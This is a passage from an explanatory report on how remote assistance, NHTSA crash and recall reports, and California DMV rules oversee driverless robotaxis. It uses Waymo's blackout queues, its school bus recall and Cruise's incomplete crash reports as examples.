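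However, Waymo's exchanges typically last seconds, not two minutes. At ten seconds each, 70 agents could answer 25,200 requests an hour, or 30 from each of the 829 cars in the blackout area. Since replies did slow down, the answers probably took longer, or far fewer than 70 agents were available for this type of request. A faulty connection could also have contributed. Outsiders cannot tell which of these happened because Waymo keeps its request rates secret. The figure of 70 agents is also from February and may not match December's staffing.

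At the March hearing, Chinmay Jain, a product manager at Waymo, said that the agents' location had made no difference and that the company can add more agents as demand rises. The example supports him on location, since an extra tenth of a second of latency hardly matters in a half-hour queue. It supports him less on staffing, because a company would have to find more than 200 additional agents trained for the question within minutes. Waymo's representatives could not say how many people the company had hired to handle surges.

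Companies can also shorten the queue by putting fewer cars into service. Zoox told the senator in its letter that it monitors how busy its agents are and makes fewer robotaxis available when they are overloaded. That keeps new trips from adding to the backlog, but cars already at junctions with dark traffic lights still need help. Missy Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University, argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that the outage showed a need to regulate how companies use remote assistance. A useful rule would test whether a fleet can cope when many cars request help with the same problem at once, which an average staffing ratio does not measure.

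### Letting cars proceed without an answer

By the end of January 2026, Waymo had set up an alert for a sudden rise in requests about dark signals. It can now also mark an area as blacked out, so that cars there treat a signal that looks dark as probably out and need to ask for help less often. If this feature had existed in December, staff could have marked the area soon after noon, five hours before the surge.

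Allison Drutchas, a Waymo lawyer, later described a larger change at a safety forum held by NHTSA. She said the company had learned that it needs to identify when and where the extra caution no longer makes sense. The car should then treat the junction as a four-way stop and "trust its opinion and proceed", even without a reply.

The change means cars no longer have to wait in the queue for an answer, but it also removes the human check from the crossings where the software was unsure. If 1,000 of 7,000 crossings prompt a request, and the car's own judgement is wrong in 1% of those, cars acting without an answer would make ten unsafe crossings. An agent who catches nine errors in ten would reduce that to one. These rates are invented, and Waymo has published no real ones. Waiting in a junction also carries some risk, and an hour-long queue can delay an ambulance.

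A blackout adds hazards that a four-way stop does not normally have. In December, police officers had to direct traffic at some San Francisco junctions. A car operating on the assumption that a signal is dead could take its turn while an officer is holding traffic back. Power may also return to one street before another, so a light assumed to be dead may be red.

The company could limit these risks by applying the change only to questions about dark signals, and by still requiring an answer when the car detects a person standing in the junction. It could also cancel an area's blackout status as soon as cars there detect working lights. In Axios's account, Drutchas did not explain how Waymo decides when to end the extra caution.

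The lesson does not apply to the Cruise collision. A car at a dark signal can cross slowly, watch the other vehicles and brake if one of them moves, so it has a chance to correct a mistake. A car with someone trapped underneath may do harm within the first metre it moves. A rule that lets cars act without an answer therefore has to depend on what they asked as well as how long they have waited.

### When police or firefighters need the car moved

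A stopped car may create an emergency that its software does not recognise, leaving people outside the car to ask for help. Early on March 1, 2026, a Waymo car near the scene of a mass shooting in Austin stopped sideways across the road in the middle of a U-turn, blocking an ambulance behind it. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* reconstructs what followed from a bystander's video.

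A police officer arrived about 30 seconds into the recording and used his phone to scan a code on the car's side, which put him in touch with Waymo. He took about another 30 seconds to get into the driver's seat, then nearly a minute, with the company's help, to switch off the automated driving and drive the car into a nearby parking garage. Waymo said the whole episode lasted under three minutes. The ambulance had taken another route, and the police said the delay had no serious consequences.

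The officer moved the taxi by following Waymo's procedure, but this took the officer away from the response to a mass shooting. The car's software had failed to handle the scene, and no remote agent moved the car in time. Koopman told Axios that people are good at muddling through unfamiliar and uncertain situations, where machine learning is weakest. The published account does not show whether the car had asked for help before the officer contacted the company.

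The same procedure can fail when many cars need attention. During the San Francisco blackout, a city 911 dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold with Waymo's hotline for emergency services, according to KQED. Waymo blamed the surge in requests for both the slow hotline and the slow replies to its cars. A California rule has since required companies to connect emergency responders with a human within 30 seconds.

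Reaching a human does not guarantee that the car will move. Patrick Rabbitt, a deputy chief of San Francisco's fire department, said that remote operators sometimes cannot move a stopped vehicle, so firefighters have to do it themselves. They or the police moved two Waymo cars by hand during the blackout. In Las Vegas, some Zoox cars got stuck in an area that police had blocked, and clearing them took about ten minutes even with remote assistants involved. *Autonomous Vehicle Traffic Delay Incident and Rapid Response* (2025) examines a case in Austin in June 2023, when illegally parked cars on a narrow street blocked two Cruise vehicles. It concludes that the remote staff handled the situation reasonably, given how little room they had.

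Responders may also need a car to stay still. When they reached the woman under the Cruise robotaxi, eight minutes after the collision, they used the car's communication link to ask remote staff not to move it. A bystander had called 911, but Koopman found no sign that Cruise had, although its staff had seen and heard the impact. Remote agents who connect to a crashed car therefore have a duty to alert emergency responders as well as respond to the car.

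The City and County of San Francisco's *Driverless AV Safety and First Responders* (2023) argues that driverless cars should respond immediately to the fire department's directions. At the 2026 hearing, the city's fire and emergency departments proposed linking their notices about areas to avoid with Waymo's software, so that fewer cars would reach an emergency scene. Waymo's representative would not commit to this. Such notices would have done little for a car already in the street when a shooting began, so Waymo would still need people to answer the police.

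Waymo told the hearing that it had increased training for the staff who answer the emergency line and had created a system for deciding which problems to handle first. A car blocking an ambulance should then come before one waiting at an empty junction. But the company has to know the ambulance is there, and in a jam that information may come from a dispatcher who is still on hold. Reserving some agents for emergency services would keep that line open no matter how many cars needed help at traffic lights that had gone out.

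## What federal crash reports and recalls show about the cause

A company that runs driverless cars may have to send NHTSA crash reports and recall reports. A crash report describes one collision. A recall report describes a safety defect, usually one shared by the whole fleet, and how the company will fix it. Both are public, apart from some redactions, but neither has to include enough detail to show whether a car missed a hazard, misjudged it or failed to ask for help. NHTSA can demand that detail once it opens an investigation.

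### Which crashes companies must report

NHTSA first ordered companies to report these crashes in 2021. The current version of the order, *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on June 16, 2025, and runs until April 2028. It applies only to the companies NHTSA names in it, including Aurora, May Mobility, Motional and Nuro. The list had 106 companies in May 2026.

The order defines a crash as a physical impact with another road user or with property that causes, or allegedly causes, damage, injury or death. A company must report a crash if the ADS was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until it ended. The duty to report begins when the company hears of the crash from any source, including a news story or a customer's complaint, even if it has not verified the facts.

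Companies must report a crash within five calendar days if someone dies or goes to hospital, an air bag inflates, a vehicle needs towing, or a vehicle strikes a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. They must report less serious crashes by the 15th of the following month if the damage probably exceeds $1,000. Below that amount, a company must still report the crash if its car was the only vehicle involved or struck another vehicle or an object.

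The ladder in the lane shows how these rules work in practice.

| What the taxi does | Report due |
|---|---|
| Runs over the ladder and needs towing | Within five days |
| Runs over it, suffers $300 of damage and drives away | By the 15th of the next month |
| Runs over it without damaging anything | None |
| Stops for it, and the car behind causes $600 of damage to the taxi's bumper | None |
| Stops for it and asks a human for help | None |

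The same failure to detect the ladder can therefore lead to a five-day report, a monthly report or none at all, depending on what the ladder does to the car. The order did not cover many of the events in earlier sections because they involved no impact, such as those in which cars drove past school buses, entered closed freeway lanes or stood at dark traffic lights. The San Antonio flood is a harder case, because it is debatable whether a car swept away by water has hit "property".

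Responding to public comments in *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), NHTSA declines to collect reports of near misses under its crash-reporting order because they would add to the companies' work. It calls the order an early-warning mechanism for choosing which crashes to investigate. NHTSA expects about 5,400 reports a year on crashes involving an ADS, and estimates that each takes two hours of staff time, including 20 minutes of a lawyer's. Staff can record what happened in that time, but they probably can't work out why the software acted as it did.

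### What changed in June 2025

Earlier versions of the order required some crash reports within one day. The 2025 amendment removed that deadline and added the $1,000 threshold. Companies no longer have to file a report for months when they had no crashes, or update old reports on a fixed schedule when they have learned nothing new. If two companies are responsible for the same car, generally only one has to report. NHTSA estimates that complying with the order now takes companies about 19,200 hours a year, down from about 31,300.

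The threshold has little effect on reports of cars hitting debris, because those crashes usually involve only one vehicle. It has more effect on reports of crashes caused by braking for harmless objects. A car that brakes hard for a plastic bag may be hit from behind, and the company no longer has to report the crash if the damage is slight and nobody is hurt. NHTSA says it set the limits to filter out many cases in which another vehicle struck a stationary driverless car. It accepts that automated driving can contribute to such crashes, but it considers minor collisions less useful for finding defects. This is reasonable for a regulator with limited staff, but it makes the data a poor guide to how often cars stop without good reason.

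The consumer organisation Consumer Reports welcomed NHTSA's decision to keep the order but criticised the new exemptions. In *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program*, it also objected that the amendment did little about companies that underreport crashes. Some later commenters asked for independent checks on the reports. NHTSA refused in May 2026, saying that verification would delay information it wants while the evidence is fresh. Instead, it compares the reports with police records, news coverage and complaints.

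Those sources are most useful when a crash has witnesses. If a driverless taxi bursts a tyre on an empty road at 2 a.m., there may be no record of it outside the company.

NHTSA did not change the order in its May 2026 decision. It is planning a regulation that would make the reporting duties permanent, which would give the public another chance to propose changes.

### Three Waymo cars that hit debris

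In April and May 2026, three driverless Waymo taxis ran over debris in Arizona and California. The tracking site Platform Aeronaut reproduces Waymo's reports to NHTSA as *Report 30270-14933* (2026) on Paradise Valley, *Report 30270-14831* (2026) on Los Angeles and *Report 30270-15157* (2026) on Mesa. The last row below, which is not from the reports, gives the distance each car would need to stop from its reported speed, using the reaction time and braking assumed earlier for the concrete block.

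| | Paradise Valley, April | Los Angeles, April | Mesa, May |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local time | 12:39 a.m. | 9:52 p.m. | 2:34 a.m. |
| Reported speed | 36 mph | 19 mph | 45 mph |
| Result | Damage | Flat tyre, car towed | Damage, car towed |
| Type of report | Monthly | Five-day | Five-day |
| Distance needed to stop | 37 m | 12 m | 57 m |

In each case, the front left tyre hit the debris while the car was going straight ahead in clear weather. The automated driving system was engaged and the car was within its operational design domain. Nobody was hurt.

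Waymo does not describe the debris's size, shape or material in any of the three narratives. It also does not say whether the software detected the debris, whether the car braked or swerved, or whether the car asked a human for help. The records have no separate entries for these facts either.

Several failures could explain the Mesa report. The software may have missed the object or mistaken a piece of metal for a harmless bag. It may have recognised the object correctly, but only at 30 m, too late for the car to stop gently. The planner may have tried to straddle the object and misjudged where the wheel would pass. The car may have asked for help and reached the debris before anyone replied. It could also have been chance, with something falling off a lorry immediately in front of the car.

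If the Los Angeles car was travelling steadily at the reported 19 mph, it needed about 12 m to stop. At that distance, the lidar in the earlier example would put about seven rows of points on a 15 cm block, so a shortage of points would be unlikely to explain a failure to detect an object that size. But the debris may have been much flatter. The report also gives only one speed, so the car may have been going faster and braked before the impact.

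All three cars hit the debris in the dark, when cameras get less light. Three reports are far too few to show that darkness contributed, especially since lidar supplies its own light.

Confidentiality does not seem to explain what is missing. A company may ask NHTSA to withhold the software version, the answer about the operational design domain and parts of the narrative, but the public copy then carries a notice that confidential business information has been removed. Waymo's three reports show the software version and the answer about the domain. The only details removed from their narratives are the day and the road names, which NHTSA withholds to protect privacy. Waymo itself publishes the full dates and locations of its reported crashes, according to its release notes (Waymo, 2025).

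Waymo could have written more about the Mesa car. NHTSA tells companies they can include any other relevant information in the narrative, and after the red-light incident in San Francisco in January 2024, Waymo wrote that its car had detected the moped and braked. A similar sentence about the Mesa car would have ruled out some of the possible failures.

### Why a count of debris strikes is not a rate

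Anyone can download the crash reports from NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, but counting the debris strikes among them takes care. All three Waymo reports list what the car hit as "Other, see Narrative", so a search has to use the narratives. Searching for "debris" would miss a report that mentions only a plank, while searching for "water" might return a report about a burst radiator. Some crashes also appear more than once, because companies file updates or two companies have different information about the same crash. NHTSA's *Standing General Order 2021-01 Incident Report*, a guide to the data, warns that entries may be incomplete or unverified.

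Even a perfect count of debris strikes would not show which company's cars handle debris best, because NHTSA does not collect the number of cars each company runs or the miles they drive. Suppose one fleet reports 40 strikes in 200 million miles and another reports 4 in 2 million. The second fleet hits debris ten times as often per mile, even though it reports far fewer strikes.

Waymo publishes its mileage, so outsiders could work out how many debris strikes it reports per million miles. That rate still would not measure how well the cars detect debris, because nobody reports how often they encounter it. If the 40 strikes came from 10,000 encounters with dangerous debris, the cars failed 0.4% of the time, but if there were only 100 encounters, they failed 40% of the time.

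NHTSA acknowledges that it did not design the order to compare companies and says it can ask for mileage during an investigation. In its letter to Waymo about school buses, described below, it asked for the number of encounters.

### What a recall report adds

A recall report can explain more than a crash report because it covers a pattern of behaviour. In it, the company has to describe the defect, the events that led to the recall and the remedy. The report also lists the affected software and its production dates, which can help identify the cause.

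For the school bus defect, Waymo listed software from August 20 to November 5, 2025. That short period suggests that one release introduced the fault, and Waymo confirms this elsewhere in the report. For the flood recall and the construction zone recall of 2026, the period begins on March 17, 2022. This suggests that the cars had long been unable to handle these hazards properly, rather than losing the ability in a recent update. The evidence is weak, though, because Waymo may have listed every driverless version without checking when the behaviour began.

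In both 2026 reports, Waymo left the field for the cause blank and did not disclose whether the cars asked for help.

Waymo also gave no cause in an earlier recall of cars that could collide with gates, chains and similar barriers. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034*, the entry for the cause is "NR". The recall followed an investigation that NHTSA opened in May 2024 based on incident reports, so such reports can help reveal a defect even when they don't show its cause.

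A recall can serve its main purpose without a stated cause, because NHTSA needs to know that a defect creates an unreasonable risk and that the remedy removes it. But it is hard to judge a remedy without knowing the cause, as the school bus recall later showed.

### The school bus recall

The school bus investigation began with a news report, not a crash report. In September 2025, the Atlanta station WXIA-TV broadcast video of a Waymo car driving around a stopped school bus. NHTSA opened its inquiry on October 17. Its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) lists the media report as the only known incident and reports zero crashes.

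The Atlanta car had come out of a side street to the right of the bus and stopped. It then drove around the front of the bus, close to students getting off, and continued down the road past the extended stop arm. NHTSA thought similar incidents had very likely occurred, partly because Waymo's fleet was driving about two million miles a week.

Waymo was already investigating an increase in how often its cars passed buses with their stop arms out, and its engineers found the defect in October during that work, according to the recall report it later sent to NHTSA. Outsiders could not see that rate. The first case Waymo knows of is from September 22, the day of the Atlanta incident. Waymo says that car slowed to 5 mph, while NHTSA says the Atlanta car stopped, so these may be two events or two accounts of the same one.

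On October 30, Waymo decided to correct the planner's priorities ahead of its normal release schedule, and it finished updating the fleet on November 17.

The Austin school district had recorded 19 violations since the start of the school year, and it asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m., according to KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025). Waymo refused, a district spokesperson told CBS News (*U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*, 2025). The spokesperson said that by December 1 the company had received its 20th citation, two weeks after it had said the problem was fixed. The CBS report does not give the date of that violation, so the citation alone does not prove that the update failed.

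In its recall report of December 10, Waymo linked 12 citations to the defect, all from September 25 to November 14. Even if all 12 came from Austin, the district had counted eight more. The recall report does not mention the others. Waymo may not have finished reviewing them, or it may have traced them to a different cause.

### The questions NHTSA put to Waymo

On December 3, a week before the recall, NHTSA sent Waymo a long list of questions in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), covering much of what the crash reports on debris leave out. For each incident without a human supervisor on board, Waymo had to say when the car requested remote help, supply any video of the remote assistance, and explain the decisions that led to the violation.

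NHTSA also asked for video combined with drawings of the paths the ADS had planned and the movements it had predicted for other road users. An investigator could use this to see whether the software had detected the stop arm before the car moved off. If it had, the mistake was in the planner or in a human's answer, and if not, the mistake began with perception.

In the letter, NHTSA asks how many times each car had encountered a stopped school bus, which would allow the agency to calculate a failure rate. Waymo had until January 20, 2026, to answer, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025). A company that does not answer fully can face a civil penalty of up to $27,874 a day for each violation, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations. The same limits apply to late or untruthful crash reports.

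NHTSA therefore has the power to find out which step failed, but only once it knows something is wrong. It learned about the Atlanta car because someone filmed it. Debris strikes at least produce a report, but nothing in the three reports from April and May distinguishes them from the thousands of others.

### Whether the school bus remedy worked

Mauricio Peña, Waymo's chief safety officer, told KSAT in December 2025 that the update had improved the cars' performance around school buses "to a level better than human drivers". That may be true, since human drivers often pass stopped school buses, as several did in Austin the following month. Waymo's safety board looked at figures on human violations before deciding on the recall, but the recall report included neither Waymo's violation rate nor the human rate. The law, however, requires drivers to stop for every bus.

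On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, which is a review of the remedy. The agency said most of the incidents reported during its investigation had occurred after November 17, 2025, when Waymo finished updating the fleet. NHTSA is using the review, which covers 2,895 vehicles, to judge the remedy and find the causes of the later incidents.

The update could have reduced violations even if most of them happened after it. The faulty software was in wide use for about nine weeks, from mid-September to mid-November 2025, while the review came about 50 weeks after the update. If there were four violations a week before the update and one a week after it, the totals would be 36 before and 50 after, even though the weekly number had fallen by three quarters.

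Waymo's reply makes such a large improvement less likely. The company told Reuters it had received no citations since March 2026. If nearly all the later violations happened by the end of that month, they fell within about 19 weeks. For them to outnumber the earlier ones, the weekly number can have fallen by at most about half. This estimate is rough because schools close for holidays, the number of cars may have changed, and people probably reported more violations once they knew about the problem.

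The lack of citations since March is encouraging, but it doesn't mean there were no violations. A police officer or a school has to notice a violation, often from video, before anyone issues a citation. Waymo's first known case did not lead to one, and the company found it only by monitoring its cars. Schools were also closed for part of the period. Waymo could provide clearer evidence by publishing how many stopped buses its cars had met since March and how many they had passed.

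The later violations may also have had a different cause. In Austin on January 12, 2026, the updated car stopped for a bus and drove on only after a remote agent gave it a wrong answer. Correcting the planner's priorities would not have prevented that. Someone who counted only cars passing buses would group the January incident with the September ones and might conclude that the same fault had returned.

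### What Cruise left out

Investigators can learn little from a crash report if the company omits the most important part. A Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged a woman in San Francisco on October 2, 2023, but the company's first written reports to NHTSA described the collision without mentioning the dragging.

Company staff also met regulators by video call the day after the crash. Quinn Emanuel's legal review found that they had played the video and left officials to notice the dragging for themselves. Internet problems had probably prevented some officials from seeing it clearly.

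The driver who had knocked the woman into the robotaxi's path would have seemed mostly to blame in an account that ended with the impact. NHTSA could not tell that the car had a dangerous fault in how it behaved after a crash without knowing about the dragging.

In September 2024, Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million civil penalty for the incomplete reports and to accept closer supervision. Two months later, in a deal with federal prosecutors that postponed prosecution, it admitted submitting a false report and agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine. It also paid $112,500 to settle a case with the California Public Utilities Commission.

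These sums are small for a company of Cruise's size, and NHTSA's penalty was about 1% of the current maximum for a related series of violations. Losing its California driverless permits probably hurt the company more. A company that expects such a loss has a strong reason to report fully if it thinks regulators will find out anyway, but otherwise has a reason to conceal the facts.

This weakens NHTSA's case against independent checks. The agency is right that verifying every report before accepting it would cause delays, but it could accept reports immediately and verify a sample later. In its letter about school buses, NHTSA asked Waymo for video that continues after any collision until the car comes to its final stop. A similar rule for every crash that injures a pedestrian would make it much harder for companies to leave out what the car did after the collision.

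### Finding a cause and correcting a defect

The NTSB is separately investigating the Austin violations, including the January incident. It determines the probable cause of an event and recommends changes, but it cannot fine a company or order a recall. NHTSA can do both, though it has to establish that a vehicle has a safety defect. It does not have to explain every incident the defect may have contributed to.

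A single event can therefore be important to one agency and of limited use to the other. If the NTSB finds that an agent in Michigan misread a dark video image, that explains one violation, but NHTSA would still have to find out whether the same thing could happen across the fleet. NHTSA can also accept a software update that makes violations less common even if nobody knows why each one occurred.

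The two investigations also depend on each other. An NTSB recommendation takes effect only if a company adopts it or a regulator requires it. A recall based on the wrong cause may not remove the danger. Waymo and the Austin school district are formal parties to the NTSB investigation, which gives the board access to people who know the software and people who saw the violations.

The agencies may have to decide whether a defect can lie outside the car. Waymo's December 2025 recall covered only the driving software, but in a letter that month NHTSA defined the system it was investigating to include related systems "on or off the vehicle" that contribute to automated driving. That definition is broad enough to cover the question a car sends, the video an agent sees and the buttons the agent can press.

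## From disengagement counts to reports of system failures and stranded cars

NHTSA's reports begin with a crash or a suspected defect. California also requires companies that test automated cars on its roads to report some events in which the car hits nothing. Until 2026, companies had to report every disengagement, meaning each time the system or the test driver switched off automated driving during a test. On April 28, 2026, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) replaced disengagement reports with reports of system failures, stranded cars and hard braking. The new reports are more precise, but they can still miss a car that drives through water it should have avoided, or one that follows a wrong answer from a remote human.

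### What miles per disengagement measured

California's original testing rules required companies to report "any situation where the autonomous technology disengages during operation", according to Automotive Fleet. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* confirms that this included precautionary and routine takeovers. Taking over to avoid hitting a cyclist and taking over to park for lunch each counted as one disengagement.

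Dividing a company's test miles by its disengagements gives its miles per disengagement. Ranking companies by this figure can mislead, because it depends on where they drive as well as on their software. Suppose one company drives 100,000 test miles on wide suburban roads with 10 disengagements, while another drives 100,000 miles in a crowded city centre with 100. The first averages 10,000 miles per disengagement and the second 1,000, but these results might well be reversed if the companies swapped routes and kept the same software.

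The instructions a company gives its test drivers can affect its disengagement count just as much. When a test car approaches the fallen ladder, a driver told to take over at the first doubt does so 80 m away, and nobody learns whether the car would have stopped by itself. A driver at another company, told to wait as long as it is safe, lets the car brake, so that company has no disengagement to report and gets a better score despite being less careful.

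Companies also had to interpret their own takeovers. If a driver took over beside a row of cones, the company could record the cause as roadworks, caution or software that had not recognised a closed lane. Only the last of these reveals a missed detection, and outsiders could not check the company's explanation without the car's recordings.

Small numbers of disengagements make the ranking even less reliable. A company with four disengagements in 100,000 miles averages one per 25,000 miles, but at the usual 95% confidence level, its true rate could be anywhere from about one per 10,000 miles to one per 90,000.

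A falling disengagement count is still some evidence of progress if a single company keeps its routes and instructions the same. The count is much less useful for driverless taxis, because nobody is on board to take over. Help from a remote assistant doesn't count as a disengagement either, however often the cars request it, because the ADS keeps driving.

### What replaced it

Some commenters on the California DMV's draft rules wanted companies to report system failures instead of disengagements. They argued that companies were spending time reporting routine deactivations that had nothing to do with safety. The DMV accepted this argument in its *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text*. In its final explanation, it wrote that disengagement reporting "did not provide meaningful safety insights", and that the new data should reflect how the system performs rather than how cautious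 a company is.

The table summarises the regular reports required by the California DMV's new testing rules, *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*.

| Report | What counts | Who reports | Due |
|---|---|---|---|
| System failure | A test driver takes over because a malfunction prevents the ADS from driving reliably | Companies testing with a driver | First business day on or after the 15th of the next month |
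| Vehicle immobilization | A driverless car stops in an active traffic lane, cannot continue, and someone must retrieve it or drive it, on the spot or remotely | Companies testing without a driver | Same |
| Hard braking | The ADS slows the car by at least 3 m/s (6.7 mph), braking harder than 5 m/s² for at least half a second, on a road with a limit of 35 mph or more | Both | 30th of the next month |
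| Miles travelled | Each car's miles under automated driving | Both | Same as system failures |
| Collision | Any crash in California covered by NHTSA's order | Both | NHTSA's deadlines |

All of these duties except collision reporting begin 120 days after the regulations take effect. On April 28, the California DMV announced in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) that some provisions applied immediately and others would follow. If the 120 days run from that date, the new reporting duties begin on August 26, 2026. Reports on system failures in September, the first full month, would be due by October 15.

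Companies may not charge passengers during testing, so a paid robotaxi service needs a separate deployment permit. California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires applicants with a Level 4 system to submit their test mileage, along with their crashes, hard braking and immobilizations from the previous 12 months. Applicants with a Level 3 system, which relies on a human to take over, report system failures instead of immobilizations. According to the law firm Covington, reporting requirements after the application depend on the company's permit and whether the car needs a driver.

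The DMV's case against disengagement counts is convincing when people use the counts to rank companies. But some precautionary takeovers happened because the driver noticed a danger before the software did, and those are valuable evidence of a missed detection. Whether companies still have to report these takeovers depends on what the DMV means by a failure.

### Is a missed ladder a malfunction?

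The California DMV defines a system failure as a malfunction in the automated driving system (ADS) or another part of the vehicle that prevents the ADS from reliably doing its share of the driving on a sustained basis. A dead camera or a frozen computer clearly qualifies. It is less clear whether the definition covers a case where every component works as designed but the software mislabels a ladder as cardboard and the test driver takes over.

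A company could argue that nothing malfunctioned, because the system did what it was designed to do. It could also argue that the ADS was not driving reliably, since the definition includes "degraded or inhibited" performance. The list of causes that companies must choose from supports the broader reading, because it includes weather, construction, the road surface and the actions of other road users, as well as hardware and software faults. The DMV therefore seems to expect some failures to begin outside the car.

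If companies read the definition differently, their totals will not be comparable, which was also a problem with disengagements. A company that reports only broken parts would appear safer than one that reports every ladder its software mislabelled. The DMV could prevent this by publishing examples of takeovers that do and do not count.

The definition also leaves out takeovers that happen only because the car has reached the limits of its operational design domain. For example, if a test driver takes over because heavy rain has exceeded the conditions the ADS was designed for, the company does not have to report that fallback unless a malfunction also occurred.

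Companies must report every takeover that counts, even if a simulation predicts that nothing bad would have happened without the driver. They must give the time and coordinates and describe the underlying cause in language a non-technical person can understand. The public federal reports on the Waymo cars that hit debris contained less information than this. A good description could show whether a car failed to detect a hazard or misjudged it, but if a company wrote only "road surface" for a flooded street, readers couldn't tell which had happened.

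The DMV can ask for more data, including up to 30 seconds of sensor data from before the event, the braking and steering commands, and video marked with the objects the software was tracking. In the ladder case, this data would probably show whether the software was tracking anything in the lane when the driver took over.

### What a hard-braking report adds

When the ADS brakes hard, companies must report what type of object it perceived and how far away the object was. The choices include another vehicle, a pedestrian or other vulnerable road user, an object on the road, a roadside object and "no recognized object". No other regular report in the testing rules requires companies to describe what the software perceived.

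Hard-braking reports could help measure unnecessary braking, which federal crash reports have covered poorly since NHTSA introduced its $1,000 damage threshold. Combined with the mileage reports, they would let the DMV calculate how often each company's cars brake hard without recognising a cause. A car that brakes for a plastic bag may still be recorded under "object on the road", so the true number of unnecessary stops would be higher.

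The distances may also show that a car reacted late. Suppose the taxi approaching the ladder at 35 mph begins to respond 60 m away. It can stop comfortably at 4 m/s², which is too gentle to require a report. If it responds only at 25 m, it needs about 6 m/s² after a delay of 0.3 seconds, so the company has to report the event and the distance. However, this is the distance at which the ladder triggered the braking. The software may have detected the ladder much earlier and braked late because it misjudged the ladder as harmless.

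A car that never detects the ladder does not brake, so it produces no report. The 35 mph limit also excludes slower city streets, such as a 25 mph street where a robotaxi brakes for a child. These reports are therefore useful for studying how cars react to things they have detected, mainly on faster roads.

### Three invented events

In the first event, an empty test car drives through a flooded dip at 30 mph. The water turns out to be 10 cm deep, and the car is undamaged. The company does not have to report this in any of the regular categories, because the car does not crash, stop or brake hard. Yet if the software had no estimate of the water's depth, the same decision on another street could have ended as it did in San Antonio. With a test driver on board, the company would have to report the event only if the driver took over and the company considered the software's behaviour a system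 failure.

In the second event, the car stops in the flooded lane and cannot continue until an employee arrives 40 minutes later to drive it away. This counts as a vehicle immobilization, so the company must report where the car stopped and for how long, who moved it, and whether the ADS or remote assistance had tried to move it first. It must also report whether the car blocked an emergency vehicle, was on railway tracks or was within 50 m of another of the company's stuck cars. But it does not have to explain why the car stopped, so the report would look much the same whether the cause was water, a closed lane or a lost connection.

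The second event would not have appeared in the reports if the car had reached a parking space before stopping, because it would not have been in an active traffic lane. It would also have been left out if a remote assistant had suggested a path after 39 minutes and the ADS had followed it, because nobody would have had to retrieve or drive the car. The rules are not entirely consistent on this second case, because the report's list of ways to clear the lane includes a command from a remote assistant.

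The DMV's definition would have covered fewer than 64 of Waymo's 1,593 long stops during the San Francisco blackout of December 2025, because in all the others the car eventually drove on by itself. The total of 1,593 is based on the California Public Utilities Commission's broader definition. That definition remains useful because, as Covington notes, the DMV's rules do not change the commission's separate requirements for robotaxi companies.

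In the third event, a driverless car waits at a junction and asks a remote assistant whether the light is red. The assistant wrongly answers that it is green, and the car crosses without hitting anyone. The company has no regular report to file. If the car brakes hard for a moped on a road with a 35 mph limit, the company must report the moped and its distance, but not the assistant's answer. If there were a collision, the company would file a copy of the federal crash report, which has no field for the answer either.

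The DMV might still hear of the third event from the police, if an officer is at the junction to see it. Since July 1, 2026, officers have been able to issue a notice of noncompliance when they see a driverless car break a traffic law. The company must pass the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if the officer marks the behaviour as dangerous. The DMV can then demand video and sensor data.

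After a credible report from the public, the California DMV can also demand a full account of an incident and everything that contributed to it, which would include a remote assistant's mistake. As with NHTSA, though, someone first has to tell the department that something went wrong.

### What a crash recording must contain

The DMV receives each federal crash report in full and can ask for more technical data. Companies must equip their test cars to store sensor data from at least the 30 seconds before a collision, and must keep that data for three years. This data should show whether a car detected an object before hitting it.

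The required recording may stop at the impact. In the 2023 Cruise collision, such a recording would have shown how the software lost track of the woman before the robotaxi hit her, but not necessarily why the robotaxi then pulled over and dragged her. Cars may well record for longer, and the DMV can ask for any additional recordings.

### Rules for remote staff

The new rules treat remote driving and remote assistance differently. A remote driver needs a permit from the DMV and must have held a driving licence for at least three years. The rules also bar people whose recent driving records include serious problems, such as a drunk-driving conviction in the past ten years. The company must assess the risk of fatigue and describe how it will reduce that risk.

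A remote assistant needs a valid driving licence, but the rules don't specify which country must have issued it. Waymo's agents in the Philippines could apparently meet this requirement, though the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey considers them underqualified. The section on remote assistants also doesn't require fatigue checks, although a tired assistant can misread a scene as easily as a tired remote driver. If Koopman is right that much remote assistance is really driving, the lighter rules for assistants apply to some people who do a driver's job.

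Companies may send a request only to an assistant they have trained and certified for that type of request. Waymo already does this, so the rule would probably not prevent a mistake like the one in Austin. Assistants must also be able to stop a car in its path and keep it there. After a collision, that could keep the car from moving again if the assistant acts before it does. This was impossible with the Cruise robotaxi.

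The staffing rules could matter more. Each company must explain to the California DMV how it decides how many assistants it needs at any time. The DMV could use this to ask what happens when hundreds of cars reach dark traffic lights at once, but the rules set no minimum number of staff and no maximum wait for a car. The DMV applies the same duties to cars in commercial service.

To get a permit, a company must also submit a description of its safety case, a structured argument that its cars do not pose an unreasonable risk. This must cover the conditions that trigger a request for help, the criteria for starting remote assistance, the response times, and the average and maximum latency. The DMV can learn things this way that the companies left out of their letters to Senator Markey. But the rules require only a "broad summary" of how requests begin, so a company may describe the kinds of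 situation that lead to one without giving a confidence threshold. The summary would also describe how the system is supposed to work, not how often it has actually asked for help.

### Thirty seconds to reach a human

The DMV's emergency-response provisions took effect on July 1, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *California Department of Motor Vehicles autonomous vehicle regulations*. Companies that run driverless cars must now certify that they have a dedicated emergency phone line, free for public agencies, and that staff answer it within 30 seconds. An official standing next to a car must be able to reach someone just as quickly through a voice link on it.

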